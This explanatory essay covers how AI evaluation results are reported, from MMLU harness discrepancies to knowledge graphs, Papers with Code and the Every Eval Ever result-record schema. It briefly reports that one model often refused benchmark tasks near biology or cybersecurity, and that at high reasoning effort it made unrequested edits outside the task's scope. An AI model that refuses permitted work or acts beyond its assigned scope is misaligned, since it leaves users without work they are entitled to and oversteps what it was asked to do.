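# Machine-readable records of AI evaluation results as a replacement for benchmark reports

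## What do benchmark tables and model cards tell a reader?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run new models on benchmarks to find out and advertise what the models can do. Researchers, customers and regulators use the scores to choose between models or to judge how risky they are. Most of these scores reach the public in tables, which appear in research papers, on ranking sites and in the material companies release with new models.

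*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared format and a public database for result records as an alternative to benchmark tables and model cards. A result record is a machine-readable entry for one evaluation result. It holds the score and the context a reader needs to interpret it, such as who ran the test, on which model and under what settings. Software can search thousands of these records at once.

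LLaMA-65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores there were well below the ones in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the scores differed because different software ran the test, even though the model and the questions were the same.

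### From a test question to a published number

One MMLU item (an item is a single question or task in a benchmark) is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. It has four answer choices, and the correct one is A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4". A program called a harness writes the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. For MMLU, the harness usually puts five other questions and their correct answers before the item to show the model the format, a setup called "five-shot".

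The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The harness gets an answer from those probabilities, or from the text that the model generates from them, and marks it 1 or 0. When the model generates text, the result also depends on its generation settings: the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token), the maximum length, and, in newer models, the amount of reasoning before the answer.

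A metric, here the percentage of correct answers, combines the marks into a single aggregate score for the whole benchmark. An evaluation run is one pass through this process with one model and one set of settings. Even the averaging involves a choice, since an average over all items gives more weight to subjects with many questions than an average over subjects does. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives an example from recommender systems, where averaging over ratings, users or items can lead to contradictory conclusions about which system is best.

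Hugging Face compared three harnesses for MMLU. Researchers at Berkeley wrote the first, along with MMLU itself, and Meta had adapted that code for its paper. The second was Stanford's HELM. The third, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, was the one the leaderboard used. The prompts differed in ways that are easy to miss. EleutherAI's version left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options, while HELM's had an extra space.

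The scoring differed more. The Berkeley code looked only at the probabilities of the four letters A to D and took the highest, so it did not matter if the model's real favourite for the next word was something else entirely. Under HELM that counted as a wrong answer, because the model's own output had to be the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness compared whole answers, letter and text together, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

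log p(answer) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Each term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to lose to short ones unless the harness also divides by the number of tokens. These are Hugging Face's results for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
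| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by seven or eight points on two of the harnesses and loses by four on the other. There is no correction factor either. Moving to EleutherAI's harness costs LLaMA-65B 15 points, leaves LLaMA-7B roughly where it was, and lifts GPT-NeoX-20B well above the 25 that guessing would earn. (Meta's own paper, *LLaMA* (2023), has yet another figure, 63.4. The 63.7 that Batzner and colleagues quote matches Hugging Face's run with HELM.)

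EleutherAI's contributors changed their harness to match the original code while Hugging Face was still writing its post, and Hugging Face later updated every score on the leaderboard. But a current model can still have two different scores on the same benchmark. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is an independent evaluator's page on an Anthropic model. The model often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so Vals AI used two other Claude models as fallbacks. On SRE Bench, it scored 22.90% with their help and 10.69% if every task with a fallback counts as a failure. Vals AI published both figures, but anyone copying the result into a table has to choose one or add a footnote.

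### Where the numbers appear

The table in a research paper is the most compact format. Meta's MMLU table lists eleven models, with accuracy for four groups of subjects and an average. The text around it specifies five-shot testing with the benchmark's own examples but doesn't identify the scoring code, which turned out to matter. Elsewhere in the paper, an asterisk marks some coding scores for Google's PaLM model that Meta's researchers read off charts in Google's paper.

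On a leaderboard, one operator often runs every model through one harness, which makes the scores easier to compare. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) tested models on all 57 subjects with the same five examples per subject, and published every prompt and answer. They still could not keep the prompts identical. Anthropic's interface rejected their standard format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

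Model cards come from a different worry. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were reacting to face-analysis systems whose errors fell mostly on darker-skinned women, which nobody had documented before the systems were in use. Their template has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
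- factors, such as demographic groups or lighting, that may affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for separate groups and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Model cards were meant to help people choosing a model compare candidates. The model's developer usually writes the card, so most of the results in it are first-party results. A result from an independent evaluator such as Vals AI is a third-party result.

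For large deployed systems, the model card has grown from one or two pages into a system card of a couple of hundred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and model welfare. The caption of its capabilities summary table gives readers much more context than Meta did in 2023, because it lists the standard settings (maximum reasoning effort, default sampling, an average of five trials).

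The comparison with rivals is weaker. Anthropic generally took other developers' figures from those developers' model cards or from public leaderboards, and six of the fourteen rows for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contain only a dash. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the Claude models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Anthropic argues that the choice of harness matters less in this version of the benchmark than before, and notes that its in-house score for Claude Opus 5 (52.3%) is close to the public leaderboard's (51.8%). But both of those runs used Claude Code, so their agreement doesn't show how much the choice between Claude Code and Codex CLI affects scores.

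Launch posts are even less systematic. Anthropic's post for Claude Fable 5 had a table of benchmark results against other leading models, followed by a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with feats, including a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and then gives prices. Readers learn something from such feats but can't compare them with another company's results.

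Results in all these formats usually omit some settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the run.

### Not comparable, or selected

People who distrust benchmark tables tend to conflate two complaints. One is about comparability. Two scores are comparable if a reader can attribute their difference to the models and not to the test conditions. LLaMA's two scores are not comparable, and neither are the scores in a comparison that Google published for Gemini Ultra. According to Mai and Liang, Google set Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, beside a GPT-4 score obtained with ordinary five-shot prompting. With five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%, which is below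 the 86.4% that Mai and Liang list as GPT-4's reported score.

The other complaint is selective reporting, which means choosing which results or tests to publish based on how they came out. A developer might leave out a benchmark, a run or a privately tested variant of the model that did badly. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) object that developers write their own model cards, so they can highlight abilities and omit failures, and that they choose which benchmarks to publish or build their own. This argument rests on opportunity and incentive, and does not establish how often developers report selectively.

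When a developer's score differs from an outside tester's, it can be hard to tell why. Mai and Liang compared their scores for 25 models with those the developers reported. For all eight models with closed weights (Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and PaLM 2), their score was lower, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. For the 17 with open weights, the gaps went both ways, and all but one were under two points. The scores alone don't show whether the developers of the closed models tried several prompts and kept the one that scored highest, whether the standard prompts suited those models badly, or whether the developers tested internal versions that outsiders cannot get, as Mai and Liang report for GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

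The two problems are separate all the same, and an invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose the developer of a model called Alder has the following scores for Alder and for a rival, Birch:

| Benchmark | Alder, harness X | Birch, harness X | Birch, harness Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 82 | 76 | 71 |
| Coding | 74 | 70 | 64 |
| Law | 61 | 69 | 60 |
| Medicine | 58 | 66 | 55 |

If the developer publishes only the algebra and coding rows, with harness X for both models, every comparison in the report is fair, and Alder leads by six and four points. But the developer has selected which results to show, so the reader never learns that Birch leads by eight points in both law and medicine and is slightly ahead on average (70.25 to 68.75).

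Now suppose the developer publishes all four benchmarks, but takes Alder's scores from harness X and Birch's from harness Y. The developer may have had no choice, if Birch's makers used harness Y. Alder now leads in every row, but the two models' scores are not comparable because they come from different harnesses, even if the developer did not select them to favor Alder.

The two tables also need different remedies. Labels naming the harness would alert readers to the problem in the four-row table, but they would not help in the two-row table, where all of them would be correct.

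### The call for finer reporting

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, mainly criticizes the use of aggregate scores. It cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An outsider could find such a pattern from item-by-item results, but these were rarely available. The paper cites an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

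Their recommendations already went some way towards a result record. They asked researchers to break scores down by the features that affect performance and to explain how they aggregate them. They asked benchmark designers to vary those features systematically and to annotate the items. They wanted everyone to release the result for every item, along with information about the item. They also briefly suggested giving sets of results a unique identifier, so that other researchers could cite them and credit the people who did the work.

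Much of this is a call for more disclosure, which developers could provide in longer reports and appendices. The case for result records goes further and rests on three claims that need to be tested separately.

Batzner and colleagues claim that results from papers, leaderboards and harness logs become comparable when they share common fields for the model, the source, the generation settings and the metric. This requires people to fill in the fields, and the fields to capture everything that affected the score. In LLaMA's case, that included whether the evaluation scored an answer's letter or the whole answer.

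Selective reporting would be harder to prevent. Reuel and colleagues complain that readers cannot tell what current reports omit. A large shared database might make some of these gaps visible, but it would not include results that nobody files, so it would need an outside source of information about which tests took place.

The most ambitious claim for machine-readable records is that they can replace written reports. This fails if reports contain information that readers need but that doesn't fit into a field. Anthropic's explanation, in its system card, of a result on the coding benchmark FrontierCode may be an example. Claude Fable 5.1 scored worse at high reasoning effort than at medium. Anthropic says that at higher effort the model more often made small edits nobody had asked for, such as a comment in a neighbouring file, and the benchmark counts any change outside the task's scope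 as a failure, even a helpful one.

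## How do scholarly knowledge graphs store findings, and did they work for AI results?

People were trying to turn research findings into data long before language models existed. Biologists took up the idea around 2010 because their literature had grown too large for anyone to read. One paper might link a gene to a disease, and another might link the same gene to a drug. A program that has both findings as data can suggest trying the drug on the disease. If the findings exist only as prose, someone has to happen to read both papers to make the connection.

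A scholarly knowledge graph is a database that stores findings as statements with three parts: a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object. An example is "gene G is associated with disease D". Statements link up because the object of one can be the subject of another, and because every gene, disease and relation has its own identifier, usually a web address. Two laboratories that use the same identifier are referring to the same gene, even if they call it by different names. Most of these databases use a standard format, RDF (Resource Description Framework), and a query language, SPARQL, which finds every set of statements that fits a pattern.

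### Nanopublications and the Open Research Knowledge Graph

A statement on its own gives a reader no reason to believe it. A nanopublication packages a finding with its background, in three parts:

- the assertion, which is the finding itself, in one or more statements
- the provenance, which covers where the finding came from, such as the experiment, the method and the people who did the work
- the publication information, which covers the nanopublication as a document, including who created it, when, and under what license

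Provenance and publication information often name different parties. If a librarian encodes a result from a company's paper, the provenance names the company and the publication information names the librarian. A reader who finds a mistake can then work out whether it came from the company's measurement or the librarian's copying.

Nanopublications usually have permanent identifiers that end in a short string of characters calculated from their content. Software produces the string by running the whole text, with the identifier left blank, through a hash function. Anyone who downloads a copy can repeat the calculation. If someone has changed a score from 71.2 to 72.1 since publication, the result won't match the string in the identifier.

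The check works on a copy from any server, which is useful if the original host disappears. But it only detects changes, so a score that was wrong when published will still pass. The publisher can also issue a different version under a new identifier.

The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG), which the German science library TIB runs in Hannover, is organized around papers instead of single findings. A paper has one or more "contributions", and each contribution has properties, such as the research problem, the method and the result. A reader can pick contributions from several papers, and ORKG shows them in a comparison table with a column for each contribution and a row for each property. This works well if the people who entered the contributions chose the same properties. If one person entered "accuracy" and another "top-1 accuracy", the table has two half-empty rows, and someone has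 to decide whether the two terms mean the same thing.

### One score, encoded twice

Take the sentence "model M scores 71.2 on benchmark B". It is awkward to encode, because it relates three things (a model, a benchmark and a number) and a statement only has room for two. The quick solution is to put the benchmark into the predicate:

M – has score on B – 71.2

The alternative is to treat the result as a thing in its own right, R, and attach everything to it:

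| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| R | tests model | M |
| R | uses benchmark | B |
| R | has score | 71.2 |
| R | uses metric | accuracy, averaged over items |
| R | uses harness | X, version 2 |
| R | counts as correct | a generated letter that matches the answer key |
| R | has examples in prompt | 5 |
| R | has temperature | 0 |

In a nanopublication, these eight statements would be the assertion. The provenance would add that M's developer ran the test.

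Suppose a reader wants to find the models that scored above 70 on B with harness X and five examples in the prompt, in tests run by someone other than the model's developer. If the records are full, software can check the harness, number of examples and tester for every result, and it excludes M because M's developer ran the test. If it has only bare statements, it can only list every model that scored above 70, including M.

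Bare statements also make conflicting results hard to interpret. If an independent tester gets 64.0 for M with a different harness, the graph will contain both "M – has score on B – 71.2" and "M – has score on B – 64.0". Nothing shows whether either is a mistake. LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 would look the same way.

Advocates of nanopublications call an assertion atomic, meaning that it is the smallest claim that can stand on its own. A benchmark result such as "M scores 71.2 on B" is incomplete without the test conditions, just as "water boils at 90 degrees" is incomplete without the air pressure. The conditions therefore belong in the assertion with the score. If they are stored in the provenance instead, a program that pools assertions from thousands of nanopublications may omit them.

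No schema (the fixed list of fields that a record must follow) can include every condition that could change a score, so two results can agree in every field and still come from different tests. In the LLaMA case, the prompts differed by as little as an extra space, and EleutherAI kept its harness's name after changing the scoring.

### What Papers with Code and ORKG kept

The best-known collection of AI results was a website, Papers with Code. According to *papers with code*, an explainer by the online course provider Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched the site in 2018, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it in December 2019. The site linked papers to their code, and anyone could add results. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on a rival site, compares it to Wikipedia. Models were ranked by score on a separate leaderboard for each combination of task, dataset and metric,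 such as image classification on CIFAR-10 measured by accuracy.

ORKG has benchmark pages with nearly the same fields. *ORKG-Leaderboards* (Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer, 2023) lists them as task, dataset, metric, model and code, with a chart of scores over time. Kabongo et al. say that results on sites like Papers with Code are not "machine-actionable", which is a little unfair, since they built their own system from data files that Papers with Code offered for download. ORKG added shared identifiers and a query language, so that a program could connect a leaderboard to everything else in the graph.

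Either site would record M's result in four fields: the task, B, accuracy and 71.2. Neither had a standard field for the harness, the number of examples in the prompt or the temperature. This was less of a problem for image classification, which the sites covered early on. An image classifier outputs one label per picture, and there are few choices to make when comparing those labels with an answer key. With language models, the wording of the prompt and the rule for reading the answer became part of the test, but the sites kept the same four fields.

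### Extracting results from papers

Volunteers couldn't keep leaderboards complete by hand, so researchers wrote software to fill them from papers. ORKG-Leaderboards, built before large language models took over this task, converts a paper's PDF or LaTeX source into plain text. It keeps only the parts most likely to mention a benchmark: the title, the abstract, the first lines of the experimental setup, and the tables with their captions. A small language model then classifies, for each of more than 1,700 known combinations of task, dataset and metric, whether this excerpt implies that the paper reports such a result.

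Kabongo and colleagues trained the models on about 2,900 papers for which Papers with Code already had entries. To provide wrong answers to learn from, they paired each paper with randomly chosen combinations from other papers. They measured success with F1, which balances precision (the share of extracted items that are right) against recall (the share of right items that the software found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

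The best model reached an F1 of 94.8 out of 100 on text from PDFs. It scored slightly lower, at 93.0, on the cleaner text from LaTeX, perhaps because those excerpts were longer.

Kabongo and colleagues concluded that the software was ready for real-world use, but its score of 94.8 was on a narrow task. Every combination in the test papers also appeared in the training papers, so the software never had to recognize a new benchmark, and it couldn't have, because it worked from a fixed list. It also doesn't extract scores, which are what readers come to a leaderboard for. In preliminary experiments, tables extracted from PDFs were too garbled, so the plan was for authors to type in their own numbers.

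Datasets were the hardest of the three fields to identify, which Kabongo and colleagues attribute to inconsistent names. Their example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, which appears in some papers as "CIFAR-10, 4000 Labels" and in others as "CIFAR-10, 250 Labels". They treat these as two names for one dataset, but the numbers give how many labeled pictures a model was allowed to learn from, and learning from 250 is much harder. People had put this test condition in the dataset name because the schema had no other place for it, so software that standardized the names would have merged two different tests.

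*A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) compares ten extraction systems, including this one. Three extract no scores, and most of the others keep only the best score a paper reports for each benchmark. An early system looked for numbers in bold type. AxCell, a later system that Papers with Code used on its live site, sorted table cells into numbers and other text, then kept the highest or lowest number, depending on the metric.

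A system that keeps only a method's best score can introduce selective reporting, which some hope databases will make harder. If researchers test four variants of a method and publish all four scores, the system omits three of them.

The position paper calls for leaderboards to cover all reported results, including baselines (the older or simpler methods that a paper uses for comparison) and variants that failed. It also calls for more detail about each result, such as the model's architecture and training settings. The drawbacks are that users would face more complicated tables and language models would have to produce much longer outputs.

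Accuracy fell sharply when systems also had to extract scores. Systems that extract only the task, dataset and metric typically have an F1 above 80, while GPT-4 reached about 70 for scores in a 2024 experiment. These figures are hard to compare because they depend on how results are averaged. When Timmer, Wan and Hou reran part of that experiment, recall was 47.5 if they averaged over papers and 34.9 if they counted all results together.

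### Extraction with newer models

Two members of the same team followed up their own recommendation. In *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) manually recorded every result in the main text of 43 papers, except those that appeared only in figures. This produced 3,568 results, compared with 295 in an earlier dataset that kept only the best results from the same papers. More than half of the 3,568 are baselines, and another 840 are variations on a paper's main method.

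They then tested how well language models could do the same work. These are the F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with and without a list of permitted names to choose from:

| What the model had to extract | With a list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| Training dataset | 81.6 | 68.4 |
| Test dataset | 81.6 | 64.6 |
| Metric | 81.3 | 63.8 |
| Score | 92.7 | 91.9 |
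| Whole record | 48.9 | 25.5 |

The model was good at finding numbers but much worse at attaching them to the right labels. A record counts as correct only if every field is correct, so small error rates add up quickly. If each of five fields is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time.

No other model scored above 48.9 with a list, and the best score without one was 30.0, from OpenAI's o4-mini. A human reader would probably have scored the models higher. Some models wrote "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" where others wrote "CoNLL-2003 English", and an exact comparison treats the two as different datasets. In a database, though, this mismatch matters because it splits one leaderboard into two. With a list, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered just under half of the leaderboards that the human records produce.

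The papers themselves cause some of the difficulty. One of the 43 labels a method a baseline in its text and "Ours" in its table. Another proposes four versions of a system without making clear which is the main one. Two annotators who labeled results as baseline, proposed method or variation agreed well from the start but still had to revise their instructions.

Surprisingly, MetaLead's records also have no field for the name of the method, though they have fields for the task, datasets, metric, score and type of experiment. Timmer and colleagues suggest that a company could use such records to spot a cheap baseline that scores almost as well as the winner. The company could see that a baseline scored 90.20, but would have to open the paper to find out which one. The researchers left method names for later because earlier annotators had often disagreed about how to label models. They recommend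 going back to the original papers for detailed experimental conditions.

Results with models from the end of 2025 were uneven. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests how well models turn various long documents into structured data. On six research papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 47 of 96 values right. GPT-5 got none right because all six of its outputs were invalid, although it did best of all on credit agreements (86.9%). Six papers are too few to rank the models, but someone needs to check the output of a tool that can fail completely on one type of document.

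By late 2026, copying numbers was no longer the bottleneck. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, built a leaderboard for models that learn from networks, such as molecules or citation links. By mid-October it held 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. The extraction runs in steps:

1. A language model reads the title and abstract and discards papers on other subjects.
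2. From the LaTeX source, another model gets the introduction, the experiment section, and the caption, first row and first column of every table, and works out which table has results for which dataset.
3. For each dataset, the model extracts the results from the chosen tables and skips ablations, which are tests of a method with some part removed.
4. The software drops results whose task or test setting doesn't match the leaderboard.

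Asking a model to extract everything at once was less reliable. Processing the whole collection takes about three days on two graphics processors, using a compressed version of Gemma 4, a fairly small open model from Google.

As a check, Ritzert gave six models a table with 26 results for one dataset. Every number they extracted was correct. Three models found all 26 rows, and the other three left out the same nine, which were method variants that a reader could easily mistake for ablations. This is only one table, but the results fit the pattern in MetaLead. The hard part now is deciding what counts as a row, which the human annotators also find difficult.

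The collection also shows that structured results can expose understated baselines. Ritzert looked for cases where a paper reported a baseline score although another paper had already published a significantly better one for the same method. At least one such case appeared in 67.1% of the papers. In 38.5% of the cases, the better score closed at least half of the gap between the baseline and the best method on that dataset. Understated baselines make new methods look better than they are, and a reader could not have noticed them from any single paper.

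The 67.1% probably overestimates the share of unfair comparisons. Ritzert did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and counted any difference as significant when neither paper reported a standard deviation. The best score of a method that appears in fifty papers will also be partly luck. Some of the better scores may come from a different test procedure. Ritzert acknowledges that the leaderboard may merge incompatible results despite several safeguards, and that judging compatibility "is non-trivial even for humans".

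The rates were lower for the Open Graph Benchmark, a group of datasets with a manually maintained leaderboard. Ritzert attributes this to how easily researchers could look up the best scores. The benchmark also prescribes how to split the data and compute the metric, so its results may simply be more alike.

### The closure of Papers with Code

Meta shut down Papers with Code on July 24, 2025, according to Coursera. The next day, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond announced a partnership with Meta to build a replacement. Codesota reports that the site closed without notice and that its old address now leads to Hugging Face, so links in older papers to particular leaderboards no longer reach them.

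Much of the data survived, because Papers with Code had published it under a license that let anyone copy it. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has five files:

| File | Rows |
|---|---|
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 |
| Datasets | 15,000 |
| Methods | 8,730 |
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 |

The evaluation tables contain the results. They have few rows because one row covers a whole task and can include many leaderboards. Codesota's figures for the site's peak are 9,327 benchmarks but only 79,817 papers and 5,628 datasets. These are hard to reconcile with the archive unless the two sets of figures cover different things.

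Material that the site hosted for its users was less safe. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, Arnaud asked whether some missing datasets would come back or needed to be uploaded again. Someone replied that the situation seemed complicated and that people were discussing it on a chat server. Arnaud found only one thread there, in which nobody knew what would happen and users had started making backups.

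Researchers who work on extraction also lost a source of training data and reference answers. Kabongo and colleagues had taken their training data from Papers with Code, and the position paper names four other datasets with the same origin. Researchers had trained the software on the work of the volunteers it was supposed to relieve, and they graded it against that work too. An archive preserves the old answers, but it has none for benchmarks released after July 2025.

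Nanopublications would have avoided some of this damage, because several servers can hold the same nanopublication and its identifier lets a reader confirm that a copy is unaltered. Someone who downloads an old leaderboard from a stranger's backup can't check this unless Meta published a hash of the file. But a leaderboard loses most of its value within months if people stop adding results and fixing mistakes, and identifiers can't prevent that.

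### The revival

Niels Rogge, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, launched a new Papers with Code in May 2026. A week later, in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), Rogge reported about 3,000 evaluation results, beginning with models that Hugging Face's own software library supports. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards. Rogge initially checked the results. Anyone can submit a paper, a blog post or a code repository, and AI fills in the task, the methods, the code link and the results. A leaderboard can now show several metrics, such as a speech recognition model's speed and error rate.

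By August, the site had indexed more than 110,000 papers, according to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 Papers with Code 논문 11만 편의 하이브리드 검색을 만든 방법* (2026), a Korean summary of a post by Rogge. That post, *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026), describes a command-line tool that lets both people and AI agents search the collection. Indexing a paper for search is much easier than extracting its results correctly, so the number of papers indexed doesn't indicate how complete the leaderboards are.

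AI has reduced the labor needed for upkeep. The old site needed many volunteers to enter results. Now one engineer can restart it, and one academic with two graphics processors can cover a research field. If the new site closed, someone could extract most of its results from the papers again in days or weeks. Corrections would be harder to replace, because they come from people who noticed that two results didn't belong in the same table, often for reasons not given in either paper. The site still depends on one company's willingness to pay for it, as it did under Meta.

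### What the papers leave out

Even perfect extraction can recover only published information. Meta's paper on LLaMA reported MMLU scores without identifying the scoring code, so no software could have filled in the field for it. Extraction also can't recover unpublished results, so an empty leaderboard cell doesn't show that nobody ran the test.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) examines how much information there is to extract from benchmark papers. It audits twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, scoring them from 0 to 1 on five points: benchmark identity, harness, inference settings, cost, and a breakdown of failures. The four papers on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66, while the eight on benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, averaged 0.38.

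None of the eight disclosed what it cost to run the models, and none fully specified the software environment with an identifier derived from its contents, which would have let other researchers confirm that they were using the same one. This is a small pilot, and papers that introduce a benchmark may differ from papers that only report a score on it, but the results are broadly consistent with the much larger audit by Reuel and colleagues.

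The trend makes it harder to build records from papers. Agent benchmarks have more conditions to record than multiple-choice exams, since the tools, the time limit and the computer environment can all affect the score, but the papers in Moghadasi's sample disclosed less about those conditions. Better language models will not help, because they cannot extract details that a paper leaves out.

Most of the missing settings are in the harness's configuration and logs on the tester's computer during the run. They disappear when someone condenses the run into a table row. A tester who saves a record at that point doesn't have to extract the settings later, but does have to decide what to include.

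## What does a machine-readable record of one AI evaluation contain?

If every tester decided alone what a record should contain, software could not combine their results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, launched Every Eval Ever on February 17, 2026 to give testers a common schema. Batzner and colleagues described the schema in full in June, after collecting structured feedback from about 40 researchers and informal comments from about 110.

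A field had to meet three conditions to get its own place in the schema. At least one existing harness or published result had to report it already, most contributors had to consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they had to expect that other testers could report it in future. Information that didn't meet these conditions went into free-form `additional_details` slots or was left out. The conditions keep the schema practical, but a setting that nobody reports yet can't get a field, however much it affects scores.

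### One record, field by field

A record is a text file in JSON, a common format that pairs names with values and can nest one group of pairs inside another. It has five blocks: the source of the result, the model and how the tester accessed it, the generation settings, the results with the meaning of each metric, and optional data on individual test items.

Here is a shortened record for Alder, the invented model from the earlier example. Suppose a company called Arbor developed Alder, and an outside group, Fenwick Lab, sent it 1,000 provocative messages from a benchmark called SafeReply. A second model then judged which of Alder's replies were toxic.

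| Field | Value | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `source_type` | evaluation_run | Taking a number copied from a paper for one from a test log |
| `source_organization_name` | Fenwick Lab | Crediting the result to the wrong organization |
| `evaluator_relationship` | third_party | Mistaking a developer's own result for an outside check |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | October 3, 2026 | Assuming that the test is as recent as the record |
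| `retrieved_timestamp` | October 20, 2026 | Taking the date of filing for the date of the test |
| `eval_library` | Harness X, version 2 | Comparing scores from different harnesses as if they came from one |
| `model_info.id` | arbor/alder-2026-09-15 | Confusing two releases with the same product name |
| `inference_platform` | Arbor's API | Assuming that Fenwick Lab ran the model on its own computers |
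| `temperature` | 0.7 | Expecting a rerun to produce identical replies |
| `max_tokens` | 500 | Overlooking a limit that may have cut replies short |
| `evaluation_name` | SafeReply | Mixing up two benchmarks |
| `source_data` | address of the SafeReply dataset | Mixing up two versions of one benchmark |
| `lower_is_better` | true | Ranking the most toxic model first |
| `score_type` and range | continuous, 0 to 1 | Reading 0.12 as 0.12% |
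| `llm_scoring` | Birch, with its grading instructions | Blaming Alder for the effects of a change of judge |
| `score` | 0.12 | |
| `standard_error` | 0.01 | Treating a rival's 0.13 as clearly worse |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | companion file, 1,000 rows, checksum | Matching the score with the wrong set of replies |

Each result has its own generation settings, so Fenwick Lab could include results from the same test at two temperatures in one record. The access field has one form for a remote platform and another for software on the tester's own machine, because the same model can produce different outputs through different providers or software versions.

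A metric's name can need as much care as its direction. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It comes from the total loss L (the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual text) and a count N:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

Some scripts calculate perplexity by averaging a model's loss over tokens, and others average it over words. For Llama-2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same total loss. For OPT-6.7B, they got 10.86 and 12.29. No fixed factor converts between the two, because models split words into tokens differently. If both results are labeled "perplexity", a reader could mistake a switch from tokens to words for damage to the model.

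The values of the source block's `evaluator_relationship` field can overlap. Besides "first_party" and "third_party", the field allows "self", for contributors who ran the test themselves. If Fenwick Lab filed its own result, both "third_party" and "self" would fit. Sites that collect other people's scores are also hard to classify. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a July 2026 list of open comments on the schema, includes a proposal to fill the field for one such site, LLM Stats, according to who produced the score, and to name LLM Stats separately as the aggregator.

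The optional companion file has a line for each item, with the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer, the score and the method used to extract the answer from the output. For agents, it can include every tool call. Each line can also have a hash of the prompt and reference answer, because item numbers don't reliably identify questions. When Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM test on matching product listings, all 1,000 item numbers were the same as the official ones, but none was attached to the same question. A newer version of a data-processing library had reordered the rows before the harness drew its sample.

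### Incomplete, duplicate and mistaken records

The schema accepts partial records. A contributor must name the source, harness, model and benchmark, and give a score with some information about the metric, but can leave out the generation settings and enter "unknown" for the harness. A stricter schema would have excluded most published results, since few papers report enough to satisfy it. A valid record may contain little more than a row on Papers with Code did, but the gaps are visible, so a researcher who needs the temperature can discard every record that omits it.

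Each run gets a randomly generated identifier. Batzner and colleagues rejected building the identifier from the model, benchmark and main settings because no fixed list of settings is sure to identify a run. Two different tests could share the same listed values, and the database would then merge their results.

Each record has a random identifier, so LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores are two separate records, each with the name of its harness. If someone submits a third score without naming the harness, the software accepts it with a warning.

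Anyone who analyzes the collection therefore has to remove duplicates first. If it contains three copies of a run that scored 80 and one copy of a run that scored 70, averaging all four gives 77.5 instead of 75, the average of the two runs. Duplicates are hard to remove because the record's internal label includes the time of filing, so the same result filed twice gets two labels. One contributor raised this problem in the July review. Software once made the opposite error, generating the same file name for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two separate sets of science questions.

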